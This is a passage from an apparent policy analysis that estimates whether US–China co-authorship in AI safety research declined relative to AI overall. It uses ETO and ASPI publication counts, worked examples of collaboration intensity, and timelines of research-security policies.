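| Field | American growth, 2019–2024 | Chinese growth, 2019–2024 | Joint papers needed, as a multiple of 2019 |
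| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large language models | 288% | 691% | 5.54 |
| AI for cybersecurity | 118% | 332% | 3.07 |
| AI safety | 66% | 365% | 2.78 |
| Autonomy | 28% | 268% | 2.17 |
| AI as a whole | 35% | 119% | 1.72 |
| Computer vision | 25% | 101% | 1.59 |
| Robotics | 14% | 86% | 1.46 |
| Language processing | 17% | 71% | 1.41 |
| Adversarial machine learning | −9% | 105% | 1.37 |
| Cybersecurity | 1% | 40% | 1.19 |

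Safety held up better than AI as a whole only if the ratio of 2024 to 2019 joint papers was more than 1.62 times as high for safety as for AI (2.78 ÷ 1.72). Joint safety papers therefore had to grow by more than 62% if the number of joint AI papers stayed the same, or by more than 94% if joint AI papers grew by 20%.

Joint papers should be compared with American output to measure the share of American papers with a Chinese co-author, and with Chinese output to measure the share of Chinese papers with an American co-author.

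| Measure | Safety papers needed | AI papers needed | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Joint share of American papers | 1.66 | 1.35 | 1.23 |
| Intensity | 2.78 | 1.72 | 1.62 |
| Joint share of Chinese papers | 4.65 | 2.19 | 2.12 |

If the number of joint AI papers stayed flat while joint safety papers grew by 50%, safety would have held up better than AI overall as a share of American papers, but worse by intensity and as a share of Chinese papers. American and Chinese officials could therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same data.

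### What is known about each field

Joint papers in AI as a whole probably grew more slowly than the roughly 11% a year needed to keep co-authorship intensity constant over five years. ETO found growth of only about 3% from 2020 to 2021, which would mean that intensity fell by roughly 8% that year if both countries' output grew steadily. The other all-AI counts are consistent with this, since joint papers levelled off at around 10,000 a year while the field kept growing. No comparable figure exists for 2024.

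Safety needed growth of about 23% a year. The best evidence on joint safety papers is a chart by Bucknall and colleagues, which ends in 2022 and shows China's share of American co-authorship instances, not the number of joint papers.

If output grew steadily, ETO's totals imply that Americans wrote about 1,510 safety papers in 2019 and 2,500 in 2024, while Chinese researchers wrote about 460 and 2,130. Suppose, for illustration, that 150 of the 2019 papers had both American and Chinese authors.

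| | 2019 | 2024, with constant intensity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| American safety papers | 1,510 | 2,500 |
| Chinese safety papers | 460 | 2,130 |
| Joint papers | 150 | 417 |
| Joint share of American papers | 10% | 17% |
| Joint share of Chinese papers | 33% | 20% |
| Intensity | 0.18 | 0.18 |

For the intensity of collaboration to stay constant, the share of American safety papers with Chinese co-authors had to rise by about two-thirds in five years, whatever its starting level. For AI as a whole, the share had to rise by only 27%. A two-thirds rise during years of investigations, visa refusals and a pandemic would be surprising, which is the main reason to think that joint safety work has become less intense. But this is an inference from national totals, and counts of joint papers could contradict it.

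### Growth from a small base

ETO's *The state of global AI research* estimated that safety research made up only 2% of AI papers from 2017 to 2022 but grew 315% over that period, while AI research as a whole grew 121%. A small field can grow by large percentages without many new papers. Indian safety papers, for example, grew 1,481% from 2019 to 2024.

A small base also makes the index noisy. If there were 150 joint safety papers in 2019, chance alone could easily have raised or lowered that number by 12, or about 8%. Every later value would carry that error, because each is divided by the 2019 number. The 2024 number also varies randomly, so a gap of less than about 20% between safety and AI as a whole could be chance. For joint AI papers, which number around 10,000 a year, random variation is only about 1%. Averaging several years would give a steadier base, although 2020 is a poor year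 to include because of the pandemic.

### Chinese growth without any policy

Growth in Chinese output can lower intensity in any field, but on its own it would lower it more in safety than in AI as a whole. If joint papers had grown exactly as fast as American output, and all the extra growth in China had come from new groups with no American contacts, there would be 1.66 times as many joint safety papers as in 2019. Keeping intensity at its 2019 level would have required 2.78 times as many, so intensity would have fallen by 40%. The same assumptions give a fall of about 21% for AI as a whole.

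Safety intensity would appear to have fallen almost twice as much as in AI research overall, even though every American laboratory had kept the same share of its work with China. A larger fall in safety intensity would therefore be weak evidence that restrictions had affected safety researchers more.

The same thing has happened across technology research. ASPI tracks 74 technologies and reports that China's share of research on them rose from 13% in 2005 to nearly 40%. A report covered in Times Higher Education's *China produces more AI research than US, UK and EU combined* found that China had become the strongest AI research partner of the US, the UK and the EU, while needing "less reciprocal collaboration than any of them".

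But Chinese growth is not entirely separate from policy. New groups in Wuhan or Hangzhou may have no American partners because they never wanted any, or because Americans were afraid to start working with them. Aghion and colleagues found that Chinese scientists in general formed fewer new partnerships with Americans after 2018. If the same happened in safety, it would have mattered more there than in AI as a whole, because safety was taking on newcomers so quickly.

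### Robustness and language models

Growth in one part of safety research could also account for much of the overall increase, but robustness is unlikely to be that part. By ETO's count, American papers on adversarial machine learning, which includes attacks on AI systems and defences against them, fell by 9% from 2019 to 2024, while Chinese papers roughly doubled. In both countries, safety papers as a whole grew much faster than papers on adversarial machine learning.

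The comparison is imperfect because ETO's safety category does not include all research on adversarial machine learning. ETO counts 8,984 Chinese papers on adversarial machine learning, which is more than its total for Chinese safety papers, so at least 2,212 of them must fall outside the safety category.

Large language models are a better explanation for the growth. ETO reports that American papers on them almost quadrupled and Chinese papers multiplied by nearly eight. It also found that papers on language processing as a whole grew more slowly, by 17% in the United States and 71% in China. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* puts the worldwide growth of language-model research at 886%. Safety researchers now often study jailbreaks, refusals and false statements by chatbots, so language models may account for much of the growth in safety papers.

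A change in topics can lower the overall intensity of collaboration even if the intensity within each topic stays the same. The invented example below assumes that American and Chinese researchers collaborate twice as intensively on robustness as on language models, and that the two groups write the same number of papers.

| | Papers per country, 2019 | Joint, 2019 | Papers per country, 2024 | Joint, 2024 |
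| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robustness | 100 | 20 | 100 | 20 |
| Language models | 20 | 2 | 300 | 30 |
| Total | 120 | 22 | 400 | 50 |
| Intensity | | 0.18 | | 0.125 |

Intensity falls by almost a third, even though researchers on each topic collaborate exactly as much as before. If language-model researchers were the more collaborative group, intensity would rise instead. Nobody has published figures on which group collaborates more. ETO's cross-border files include language models as a field but do not separate out the safety papers, and they have no separate series for adversarial machine learning.

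### Who employs safety researchers

Safety researchers are more likely than other AI researchers to work for large companies. The same six American companies publish the most AI papers and the most safety papers. In ETO's data, they account for up to 11% of American safety papers and up to 7% of American AI papers. Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu account for up to 5% of Chinese safety papers and up to 2% of Chinese AI papers. These are upper limits because a paper by two companies counts twice.

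It is unclear whether the involvement of company researchers makes joint safety work more resilient. They are less exposed than professors to US federal disclosure rules, but more exposed to export controls and, mostly since 2025, to Chinese travel limits.

According to ETO, nine of the ten institutions that publish the most AI research are Chinese, including Beihang and the Harbin Institute of Technology, which are both on the US Entity List. Neither is among the ten largest publishers of safety research, which could suggest that the listings affect safety research less.

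Beihang and Harbin are missing from the safety top ten, but the list is too short to show whether they are less active in safety than in AI generally. Each writes about 2% of Chinese AI papers. If each also wrote 2% of Chinese safety papers, it would have about 135, far below the 326 needed to reach the top ten.

Robotics and computer vision are better places to look for an effect of the listings. By ETO's count, the Harbin Institute of Technology wrote about 3.9% of Chinese robotics papers and Beihang 3.0%. In computer vision, ETO lists SenseTime and Huawei among the ten companies with the most papers. If listings discourage joint papers, joint papers in these two fields should have fallen further below their benchmarks than those in a field with fewer listed institutions. ETO's cross-border data cover both fields, but nobody seems to have published that comparison.

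### Sensitive topics

Some safety research involves information that governments want to protect. Bucknall and colleagues note that tests of whether a model can help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons could leak national-security information to partners. National guidance tends to ask academics to consider whether anyone could misuse the knowledge a joint project produces and whether their partners have military links. It may also tell them to check partners against sanctions lists and consult the Commerce Department's list of controlled items. A professor planning a joint paper on biological weapons would have more reason to give up during these checks than one studying unfair loan decisions.

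These sensitive topics probably make up too little of ETO's very broad safety category to explain a large difference. They matter more in narrower collections of papers on the most advanced models, such as Concordia AI's.

Cybersecurity is a possible comparison because it is also sensitive. According to ETO, overall cybersecurity output hardly changed in the United States from 2019 to 2024 and grew 40% in China, so joint papers needed to grow only 19% to keep pace. If they fell while joint work in less sensitive fields kept up, sensitivity would be a plausible cause. ETO reports that research on AI applied to cybersecurity grew 118% in the United States and 332% in China. That growth is closer to the pattern in safety research, but ETO does not track joint papers on the topic separately.

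### Do the breaks match the policies?

The clearest break in any of these series is in ASPI's data, where joint work across 74 technologies peaked in 2019. ASPI says the decline that followed coincided with American research-security policies, notably the China Initiative, but the timing also fits several other causes.

The comparison is difficult partly because papers appear long after the work begins. If the decline began in 2020, it would reflect projects that never started, and how much earlier they would have begun depends on the field.

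| Time from starting a project to publishing it | When projects published in 2020 began | Measures and events around that time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 months | mid-2019 to mid-2020 | Huawei's listing, the pandemic, Proclamation 10043 |
| 1 year | 2019 | China Initiative, NIH investigations, Huawei's listing |
| 2 years | 2018 | NIH investigations from August, China Initiative from November |

If researchers publish about two years after starting a project, they would have begun most of these projects before either the NIH investigations or the China Initiative. The decline would then need an earlier cause, such as the change in rhetoric that Flynn and colleagues date to 2016. If the lag is six months, the pandemic could explain much of the decline. AI researchers often publish quickly, while materials scientists may take years, so the effects of the same policy could appear at different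 times in different fields.

The pandemic and China's growth affected all of China's research partners. Yet in the ASPI and ETO figures described earlier, China's work with Britain did not level off until 2021, and its work with Italy and, in AI, with several Pacific countries kept growing until at least 2021. This suggests that something specific to the United States contributed to the decline in US–China work. The comparison does not show which measure was responsible, because the investigations, the listing of Huawei and the visa proclamation all came within two years, during a trade war.

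The published evidence shows no break in US–China co-authorship on AI safety. China is still the top foreign partner of American safety researchers, but its rank could have stayed the same even if co-authorship fell. A break in the yearly counts would be especially hard to interpret in 2023, because the United States imposed its main chip controls in October 2022 and OpenAI released ChatGPT the following month. The controls could have discouraged joint work, and ChatGPT drew many new researchers into the field, so either could have lowered collaboration intensity that year.

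Any gap between safety and the rest of AI would also be hard to attribute to a particular measure. None of the American measures in force by 2024 singled out AI safety, so they could affect it differently from other AI research only through the people who do the work, such as researchers who have federal grants, were born in China or have collaborators at listed universities.

Initial data showed a dip in joint US–China AI papers in 2021. Sellitto told Tech Monitor that political tension and the China Initiative explained it, and the timing fitted. Revised data later found an increase instead, which shows how easily matching dates can mislead.
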